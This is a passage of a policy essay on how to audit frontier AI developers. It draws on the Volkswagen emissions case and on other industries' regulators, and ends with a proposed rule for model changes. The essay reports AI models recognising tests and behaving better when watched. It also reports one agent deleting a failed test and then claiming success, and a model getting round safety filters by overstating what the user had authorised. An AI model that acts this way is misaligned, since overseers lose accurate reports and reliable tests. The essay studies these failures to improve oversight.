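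Emissions from new diesel cars have fallen a great deal. Germany's environment agency estimated in 2017 that the average diesel car approved under the latest standard, but before road tests were required, emitted 507 milligrams per kilometre in real driving, more than six times the laboratory limit of 80. Independent tests of models approved since then have generally found averages near or below 80 milligrams, although some models do much worse in cold weather or under hard acceleration. The limit stayed the same, so it cannot explain the fall. Road testing probably explains much of it, with some help from better exhaust technology and manufacturers' fear of prosecution.

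Repairs to the older cars achieved less. Researchers at the University of York measured exhaust from passing traffic in Britain and found that emissions from the recalled Volkswagen engines had dropped by about a third.

### How often AI models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. As in the laboratory tests of Volkswagen's cars, the test conditions can provide clues. For an AI model, these might include a company with an implausible name or a password left where a dishonest agent would look for it.

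In 96% of runs of one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading that reasoning.

Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, but it measures something narrower than AISI's 96%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator examines transcripts of an automated audit with tools that read the model's internal state, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Anthropic's figure is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more, so a model that briefly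 wonders about a test and carries on as before would count towards AISI's figure but not Anthropic's. The share was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5.

Other developers' models show the same tendency. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of evaluation awareness than for GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In June, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research had found evaluation awareness in several Chinese models and given Kimi K2.6 a score of 60%. These results are not a sound basis for ranking the companies, because each tester used different scenarios and counted different things.

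### Why a stated suspicion is weak evidence

A model's remarks about being tested give auditors a poor indication of whether its behaviour in the test is unusual, partly because the number of remarks can change for unrelated reasons. Claude Mythos Preview commented on being tested about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings, attributes the increase more to additional refusals and new ways of phrasing them than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

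A model can also suspect that it is being tested without writing this down. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes an experiment by the non-profit laboratory Transluce, which gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the person appeared to be an employee of an AI company, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer did. Newer models also need less written reasoning to solve problems. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the hardest problems earlier models could solve this way. Anthropic's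 *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

AISI treats a model's tendency to distinguish tests from real use separately from its ability to do so. A model that never raises the subject might still guess correctly if asked. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined both the tendency and the ability in four models that played a research assistant at an AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research.

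A model that correctly suspects it is being tested may not behave differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, whereas Volkswagen's cars did better in tests than on the road. Telling a model that it was in a test produced no significant change. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and correct and false descriptions of the purpose moved them in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

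A small experiment on a newer model gave a result closer to the Volkswagen case. The experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), used a honeypot, a task with a deliberately tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line hardly changed Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated much less than other models across a set of honeypots, but it still cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws.

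These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work. They may be compatible with those of Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line announced a test and also stated that it was about behaviour, which gave the model a good clue to what the tester wanted.

An invented example shows why auditors need to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it detects a likely test. Suppose a developer claims that its model gives dangerous help on at most 1 in 1,000 biology requests. The actual rate is 1 in 10,000 when the model detects a likely test and 1 in 200 when it doesn't. An auditor sends 10,000 requests, and the model detects a likely test in 96% of them. On average, those 9,600 requests produce about one dangerous answer and the other 400 produce two. The total of about three in 10,000 is well below the claimed limit, but ordinary users, whose requests don't trigger the detection,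 would get dangerous answers at five times that limit.

The auditor could examine separately the 400 cases in which the model did not suspect a test, but there would be a 13% chance that they contained no dangerous answers. The auditor would also have to know which cases they were, and the model's output might not show this. This is why cheema criticises the Mythos 5.2 system card for reporting how common evaluation awareness is with little or no estimate of how much it changes behaviour, or in which direction.

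### A deception that nobody planned

Volkswagen's engineers built the software deliberately. The company admitted when it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 that they began designing it in 2006, after realising that their new diesel engine could not meet US limits and still attract buyers. Some cars later developed faults, and the engineers suspected that the software was staying in test mode on the road and straining the exhaust system. They kept the software and added the steering wheel check so that it would recognise tests better.

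An AI model can also learn to behave differently in tests and in use, even if nobody intends it. During training, a developer scores the model's answers and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the developer penalizes cheating only in exercises that look artificial, the model may learn not to cheat in artificial-looking situations but learn much less about not cheating in real ones. The developer would see excellent scores and could sincerely believe that they reflect how the model behaves in use.

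An auditor of a language model can't rely on the kind of evidence that convicted Volkswagen. Investigators had emails and witnesses, and computer scientists later found the test-recognising code in copies of the cars' software. A language model has no such code to find, and an auditor who interviewed its developers might find only people who trust their own tests. Anthropic's readings of a model's internal state are the nearest equivalent to inspecting the software, but they depend on a judge's interpretation. Checking that the released model is the audited one would not help, because both would have the same weights and the same tendency to behave differently in tests.

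### Evidence from real use

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". The same reasoning supports testing cars on the road. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after incidents. Auditors can draw on records from the monitoring and investigations.

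Samples of real conversations are the most direct evidence of how models behave in use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real programming sessions from a public collection and from Transluce's own work. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously overstated its success. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. Anthropic monitors its staff's use of its models and found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the model's monitored responses. At a rate of 0.01%, a staged test of 3,000 responses would have only about a one in four chance of including at least one case.

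Most conversations are private, so an outsider cannot freely read them. The auditor could install a program on the developer's computers to grade a random sample of conversations, and take away only the totals. A second program could remove names and other personal details from the few conversations that a person needs to read. The auditor should choose the sample, for the same reason that European authorities now choose which cars to test. But some business customers forbid the developer to keep their conversations, so no sample would include them. The second program can also miss personal details, or delete the detail that made an answer dangerous.

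Rare dangers are hard to find by random sampling. If one conversation in 10,000 concerns biological weapons, an auditor who wants 3,000 of them has to search about 30 million. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, raised a different objection, telling Krywko that random sampling "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". Staged tests can show what next month's model will do and how the current one will respond to an attack that nobody has yet tried, which a sample of this month's conversations cannot.

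Incident records, such as those of the 2026 break-ins, show what happened when the consequences were real. An auditor can use them to design new tests and to check whether the developer fixed the cause, but not to calculate a failure rate, because they include only the incidents that somebody noticed. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

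Tests built from real tasks combine some advantages of both approaches. The tester takes a real piece of work, stops it just before the point of interest, and has the new model continue from there. The tester can do this before release, and the model still receives a real request with its untidy details. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misbehaviour from simulations based on programming work by the company's own staff.

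The method works best when the model only has to write an answer. If it has to act, the tester must simulate the files, websites and colleagues the original agent dealt with, and if the simulation responds oddly, the model can detect that it is being tested. The tasks also come from people who were using an older model, so they leave out anything people will try only once a more capable model exists. A tester who used tasks from programming work at OpenAI would learn little about how the model handles biology requests from the public.

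Auditors can check how well a staged test predicts real behaviour by measuring the same thing in the test and in real use, as the West Virginia researchers did with the two Volkswagens. OpenAI has started to track the difference between the two for its own models. An auditor could ask to see the figures and repeat some of the measurements, but only for behaviour common enough to appear in a sample of real use. Dangerous help with biological weapons is probably too rare, so an auditor checking a claim about it would still depend mainly on staged tests.

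## Which parts of industrial regulation carry over to AI developers

Frontier developers could adopt some of the older industries' methods now. Their computers can compare a running system with an approved record far more often than power companies do, and a common fund could pay their auditors, as one did in Gujarat. Methods that depend on calculating the chance of an accident carry over badly because nobody can yet calculate this for a frontier model. Licensing carries over in part, since a government could license a developer before anyone knows how to license each model.

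### The cases compared

| Case | Who gives permission? | What evidence? | Who chooses and pays the checker? | How are changes handled? | What follows a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | The NRC, before operation | Safety analysis report, kept up to date | The NRC employs inspectors; plants pay fees | Eight criteria decide which need approval | More inspections, fines, shutdown |
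| US electric grid | No safety licence; companies register | Records, logs, interviews | Location decides the auditor; electricity users pay | The company approves them and checks for others | Repairs, sometimes a penalty |
| US corporate accounts | Nobody approves accounts in advance | Accounts, records, tests of controls | The company chooses and pays | A new audit each year | Corrected accounts, SEC action |
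| Gujarat factories (experiment) | Not part of the experiment | Pollution readings, some repeated | Random assignment; a common fund pays | Visits in three seasons | Closure or loss of power, mostly for the worst |
| US aircraft | The FAA, for each design and plane | Tests and safety analyses | The manufacturer's own staff do much of the checking | The maker reassesses changed and affected parts | Grounding, production limits |
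| US medical AI | The FDA, before sale | The company's test results | FDA staff review the company's tests | Some approved in advance, with tests | Recall or software update |
| EU cars | National authorities, before sale | Laboratory and road tests | The maker pays for approval tests; authorities also choose cars to test | Tests of cars already in use | Recall, fines |
| Large platforms in the EU | No approval | Data, interviews, tests of algorithms | The company chooses and pays | Audits must cover the whole year | Recommendations, fines |
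| AI developers in Illinois from 2028 | No approval | Safety framework and internal records | The developer chooses and pays | The developer writes the criteria | Penalties of up to $3 million |

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine systems of industrial regulation, eight American and one European. It finds that public bodies did more of the checking where an accident could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, and the evidence was sensitive or expensive to verify. The paper scores each industry from 1 to 3 on factors like these. Cybersecurity at nuclear plants averaged 2.66, aviation 2.43, grid cybersecurity 1.86 and corporate accounts 1.43.

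Advanced AI scored between 1.7 and 2.86, depending on how dangerous it turns out to be, so people can use the scores to argue for private auditors if they think the risks are modest, or for government inspectors if they fear a catastrophe. The study also describes who does the checking but doesn't measure how well it works. It counts aviation among the industries where public bodies are heavily involved, yet Boeing's own employees checked much of the 737 MAX.

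### Permission, safety cases and changes

A licence to operate suits a nuclear plant because the reactor starts on a particular day, and engineers broadly agree on what it needs before then. An AI model has no single start date, since the developer's staff may use it for months before customers do. No one can examine a finished model and say with confidence that it is safe, either. But a government could license the developer on conditions that officials could check today, such as admitting inspectors, keeping records and protecting the model's weights.

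A safety analysis report depends on agreement about which accidents to consider and how to calculate their effects. Engineers can calculate how much water a pump must deliver after a pipe breaks, but developers have no similar way to calculate how many attacks a biology filter will prevent. A regulator could still require a written safety argument and pay outsiders to look for flaws in it, as METR did with Anthropic's reports, but the regulator's approval would mean much less than the NRC's.

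Change control carries over better. It requires criteria that the company didn't write and a precise description of the approved system, which hashes and signed logs can largely supply. However, the effects of a change are harder to predict in AI. Engineers can trace how a new chiller affects a generator, but further training can alter a model's answers on subjects the training never touched. A rule for AI would therefore have to rely more on tests and less on reasoning from the design.

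The grid's recurring configuration checks are the easiest mechanism to copy. They work if the baseline lists everything that matters, which for a model includes the weights, filters, instructions, tools and routing. A developer could automate the comparison and run it every hour, instead of every 35 days as on the grid, but a match would show only that the system was the approved one.

### Inspectors and auditors

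The NRC can station resident inspectors at every plant because there are few plants, and each has enough work for two inspectors. There are even fewer frontier developers. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give each developer a standing team of government examiners. The blueprint's fictional account of a year under this system has 10 to 12 examiners at one company. Examiners would need access to test logs and staff messages, because walking around an office reveals much less than walking around a power plant. They would also need to recognise a warning sign, which the inspectors at Davis-Besse did not. Resident inspection carries over to AI developers if the government can hire people with that skill.

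Accreditation is harder to carry over because AI auditors have not agreed on what a competent audit involves. Accountants broadly have, which is why they can take examinations. AI auditors are also scarce. ARI says there is no healthy market of private verifiers, and the policy writer Anton Leicht considers METR the closest to an organisation that can both investigate incidents and work inside a developer. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill text that Representative Jay Obernolte prepared in July, would let applicants propose their own methods and have a Commerce Department official judge those methods. That makes sense in a young field, but the official would have no proven method to compare them with. For now, accreditation could establish that an auditor is independent, experienced and careful with secrets.

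Developers could start paying into a common fund immediately. Random assignment may have to wait for some kinds of test until several auditors can do them. ARI would pass verifiers' fees through a fund run by the regulator and limit how much of a verifier's income could come from one developer. A verifier with five clients paying equal fees would still get 20% of its income from each, enough to worry about losing one. The fund would remove that worry only if its administrator also assigned the jobs. ARI's final stage would partly address this by having the developer choose one verifier and the government another for each type of risk, with a review if the two disagreed markedly.

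PCAOB inspectors judge an audit by reading its working papers, which they can do because auditing standards specify what the papers should contain. An inspector of AI auditors would have weaker standards to apply but could repeat some of the auditors' tests. This kind of inspection would carry over well if the government kept enough experts. ARI wants officials to permanently carry out a share of the examinations themselves, partly so that they can reproduce a private verifier's work.

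### Penalties, peers and insurers

The NRC grades a fault by estimating how much it raised the chance of core damage. No AI regulator could say whether a skipped test made a catastrophe 1% or 0.001% more likely, so it would have to grade conduct instead, for example by how long the fault lasted, who found it and whether the company hid it. Under the FRONTIER Act, most violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $10 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). High maximums may change little if companies don't expect to face them. In Gujarat, only the dirtiest factories faced a real prospect of severe penalties, and the rest cleaned up little.

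Nuclear operators let other companies' staff inspect their plants because an accident at one could harm them all, and because they have fewer secrets to protect from one another. An accident at one AI developer could also harm the others, but AI developers compete fiercely and guard their methods, so peer review carries over poorly. Insurers would also struggle to set premiums without peer-review grades or past catastrophes to base them on. Sharing incident reports is more realistic, and OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 has already led Anthropic to search its own records.

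### Replies to the main differences

A nuclear regulator can compare an estimated risk with a numerical benchmark. Under the FRONTIER Act, the test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and there is no maximum probability. Two reviewers could agree on every test result and still disagree about the model because one expected it to do more for medicine. Nuclear regulators also started without numbers. They required wide safety margins and duplicate equipment for the more than 15 years that commercial reactors ran in the United States before the first full study of accident probabilities appeared in 1975. Developers could similarly isolate and monitor their models more than they think necessary. The comparison is limited, though, because reactor engineers at least knew which physical process they had to prevent.

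The lack of settled standards is a more practical problem. Khan (2026) objects in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that a blueprint OpenAI published in June relies on measurements and certified assessors that do not yet exist. One reply is that many checks, such as confirming that a test environment is cut off from the internet, need no new science. Standards could then develop from what examiners find, and ARI proposes that the regulator revise them at regular intervals.

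Frequent releases would overwhelm a regulator that tried to approve each one. In ARI's fictional year, government testers have 30 days to examine a new model before staff can use it. If the same rule applied to updates released every two weeks, the testers would always have at least two examinations under way. The regulator could reserve long examinations for large changes, but it would need a rule for deciding which changes are large.

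Rules that take effect when a product is sold don't cover models that a developer uses only internally, so aircraft and medical devices are poor guides here. Nuclear licensing is a better one, because a licence covers a plant's operation whether or not it sells electricity. ARI likewise counts internal use as deployment. Officials would still have to learn that the model existed, which is another argument for having examiners on site.

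The shortage of outside experts is the most serious difference, because nearly every other remedy depends on them. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public staff to audit advanced AI, with up to a dozen people examining a single threat. They based this on staff numbers in other industries, adjusted for the AI industry's revenue. The estimate is very rough, since the adjustment gives at least 1,250 people when it starts from the 40 in nuclear cybersecurity but at most 900 when it starts from the 1,800 in aviation.

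Leicht doubts that the government has the talent, and notes that outside evaluators already have good relations with developers' safety teams. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills replies that agencies can attract people by letting them make real decisions in the public interest. That may work for a few dozen people, but whether it would work for hundreds is much less certain.

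### The argument for licensing

A licensing law would forbid companies to train or use a frontier model without permission. The case for one rests on four premises:

1. A frontier model could contribute to a disaster that no later payment could put right.
2. The developer would bear only part of the cost, so it will accept more risk than the public would.
3. Checks that begin after release, or after an incident, may come too late.
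4. Officials can judge models or developers well enough for a permission requirement to prevent more harm than it causes.

Some people reject the first premise. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and would rather apply existing laws to particular uses of AI. But the premise requires only that a catastrophe is likely enough to matter, given the damage it would do. The second premise is hard to dispute, because a company can lose no more than it owns.

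The third premise is more convincing for some models than for others. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. A model used only inside the company can also do harm before the developer notices, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Lorica asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model was safe enough. At present, officials could reasonably judge whether a developer keeps proper records, seals its test environments and reports incidents, but they have much less basis for judging whether a particular model is safe. The argument therefore supports licensing developers before licensing models.

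Much of the disagreement between current proposals is about what happens when officials are unsure. A company that needs a licence has to wait for one, but if officials can only block a model, the company can go ahead until they act. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes letting the government block or deter dangerous deployments, though it would accept lighter rules at first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares this with the FAA's inspections of aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Khan points out that under OpenAI's June blueprint, the government's evaluator could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed a deadline. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory evaluation before release, as Stanciuc reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules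 before it adjourns* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency, but the Secretary must justify a suspension order if the developer challenges it. A first order expires after 45 days.

Other bills are closer to a licence. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill would prohibit companies from deploying advanced AI unless they took part in federal testing, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes the result as a permit system in which the regulator could also change the definition of "advanced".

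Officials may hesitate to act even when a company needs a licence to operate, as the NRC did over Davis-Besse. Hesitation would be less dangerous if licences were short-term and expired unless the company showed that it still met the conditions.

Opponents of licensing have three main objections.

One risk is capture, in which officials come to favour the companies they license, especially if they hope to work for them. Khan adds that a body that keeps revising its own standards is open to influence from whoever understands the technology best. Rotating staff, making them wait before joining a developer, and publishing the reasons for each decision would help. Private auditors face the same temptation, and usually have fees at stake as well.

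Mandatory audits could entrench large firms because compliance costs weigh most on new companies. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a "tollbooth" at the edge of the frontier. If the checks cost $20 million a year, they would equal 20% of the training budget of a company that spends $100 million, the minimum at which ARI's rules would apply, but 0.2% for one that spends $10 billion. A higher threshold would exempt more small companies but could miss a dangerous model that was cheap to make. A sliding fee would reduce the burden on smaller companies, but large developers would still have more influence over the standards.

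A month's wait for approval could hold back a useful medical tool or a better defence against hackers, and developers in other countries might not have to wait. Setting a deadline for the regulator limits the delay. But if a model can be released whenever the deadline passes, an understaffed regulator will end up approving models it has not examined. A better arrangement would let officials extend the deadline once, with written reasons that a court could review.

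### Rival designs

Wills proposes government supervision, a method developed in banking. Supervisors can read internal documents, question staff and attend meetings, then decide how to respond. They might give informal advice about a small problem and delay a launch over a serious one. The law would ban activities such as training above a set amount of computing power unless the company accepts supervision. This amounts to licensing the company with few detailed rules at the start, an approach that suits a technology that changes quickly. But Wills acknowledges that so much discretion can lead to arbitrary decisions, leave companies unsure what the law requires, and expand over time into matters unrelated to severe risk.

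Continuous supervision adds a permanent team for each company. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the country's eight largest banking groups. Such a team learns which of a company's tests are serious and which are a formality, and can notice when a test that used to take six weeks takes two. But it can also grow too close to the company, and because it studies only one, it may miss a problem that several share, such as reliance on the same supplier of test environments. Bank supervisors now also examine the same issue at several banks at once.

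Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, agree that rules should apply to companies, and explain why a threshold based on the computing power used to train each model works badly. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, outperformed many larger ones in mathematics and coding, but its training almost certainly used less computing power than a proposed Californian threshold. Companies can also disagree about what to count, such as failed training runs or the computing power used to create training data. A threshold based on a company's total spending on AI research avoids most of these disagreements, but would still miss a small company that found a much cheaper method.

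Stein and colleagues would divide the work by sensitivity. Public bodies would conduct tests that need deep access to a model or could reveal how to make a weapon. Private auditors under public oversight would examine companies' governance and most of their security, and run simpler tests that need only a model's answers. For the claim about biological weapons, officials would try to get dangerous instructions from the unfiltered model, and a private firm could check that staff had followed the release procedure. The division makes good use of the few officials with security clearance, but someone has to combine the findings of both groups. For example, a private auditor who learned that staff had skipped a biology test would need to tell the officials that week.

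ARI and Leicht disagree about who should examine developers first. ARI would have the government do all the examinations until private verifiers are ready, and would never let those verifiers decide whether a framework is good enough. Khan similarly suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent while there are only about five leading developers. Leicht would embed private evaluators first, at the White House's request if Congress does not act, partly because placing officials inside companies gives the government too much power over them. The evaluators would report to the government, which would decide what to do. Leicht's plan could start sooner than ARI's, but evaluators whose access depends on a White House request would have less protection than inspectors with a legal right of access.

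Supporters of lighter rules emphasise how little anyone knows. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence while public bodies check their claims, so that governments learn more before committing to rules that may not work. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that, up to June 2026, the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had become law. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework* (Londono, 2026) argues for a single federal law that overrides the states' rules, because complying with a patchwork is costly and confusing.

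The lighter approach is reasonable if serious harm is still some years away, or if warning signs will come first. The incidents of 2026 were warning signs of a sort, and developers found some of them only months later. That is a reason to give outsiders a right of entry now, even if detailed safety rules come later.

### A change rule for a frontier model

All of these designs need a way to decide which updates require a new assessment. The FRONTIER Act would give a Commerce Department official 180 days to write criteria for a "substantial modification". The bill defines this, almost circularly, as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new risk assessment necessary. "Deployed" here means supplied to someone outside the company.

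A better rule could combine the NRC's criteria with the FDA's advance approvals. The developer would compare each change with the last version that had a full assessment, so that small changes could not add up unnoticed. It would then choose one of three routes:

- **Record it.** The model's files, permissions and safeguards are the same, and its answers to test requests stay within their normal variation.
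- **Notify the auditor and release it.** The regulator has approved this kind of change in advance, and the new version passes an outside auditor's tests, which use requests the developer has not seen.
- **Wait for approval.** The change fits neither of the other routes or meets any of the criteria below.

The developer would have to wait if a change would:

1. raise the model's measured ability in a dangerous field by more than an agreed margin;
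2. let through more harmful requests than an agreed limit allows;
3. give the model new tools, permissions or access to systems, including inside the company;
4. open it to a new group of users, or let outsiders download or retrain it;
5. weaken the monitoring or the means of shutting the model down;
6. alter the tests or grading rules on which the last assessment relied.

The developer would first decide which route a change takes, but the auditor would see the log the same day and could move the change to a stricter route. The developer could release an urgent fix at once if it only tightened the safeguards, with a review afterwards. Otherwise the rule would discourage quick repairs, as critics say the grid standards do.

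Three hypothetical updates show how this would work. In the first, a developer moves half its traffic to new servers. Attestation shows that the new servers use the same files and settings as the old ones, and their answers match, so staff record the change and continue. If the answers differed, as they might have during Anthropic's server fault in 2025, the developer would have to find out why before moving more traffic.

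In the second example, the developer retrains its biology filter. At the last full assessment, the filter blocked 4,980 of 5,000 secret harmful requests, or 99.6%. The regulator has approved retraining in advance if the rate stays above 99% and no more than 0.3 percentage points below the assessed rate. The new filter blocks 4,970, a fall of 0.2 points, so the developer notifies the auditor and releases it. Two months later, another version blocks 4,960. That is only 0.2 points below the previous filter but 0.4 points below the assessed one, so the developer has to wait. The limit also makes statistical sense, because chance could easily produce ten extra failures but is much less likely to produce 20.

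In the third update, the developer lets a research model start its own training runs and edit the code that monitors it. The weights stay the same, and the change would probably not count as a substantial modification under the FRONTIER Act, because nobody outside the company uses the model. But it meets the third and fifth criteria of this rule, so staff cannot make the change until the regulator approves it.

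The rule works only if somebody has thought of the right tests. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so its sycophantic update to GPT-4o would probably have qualified for release if the regulator had approved routine retraining in advance. To limit the damage from such gaps, the regulator could require developers to release each retrained model to a small share of users first and keep the old version ready to restore.
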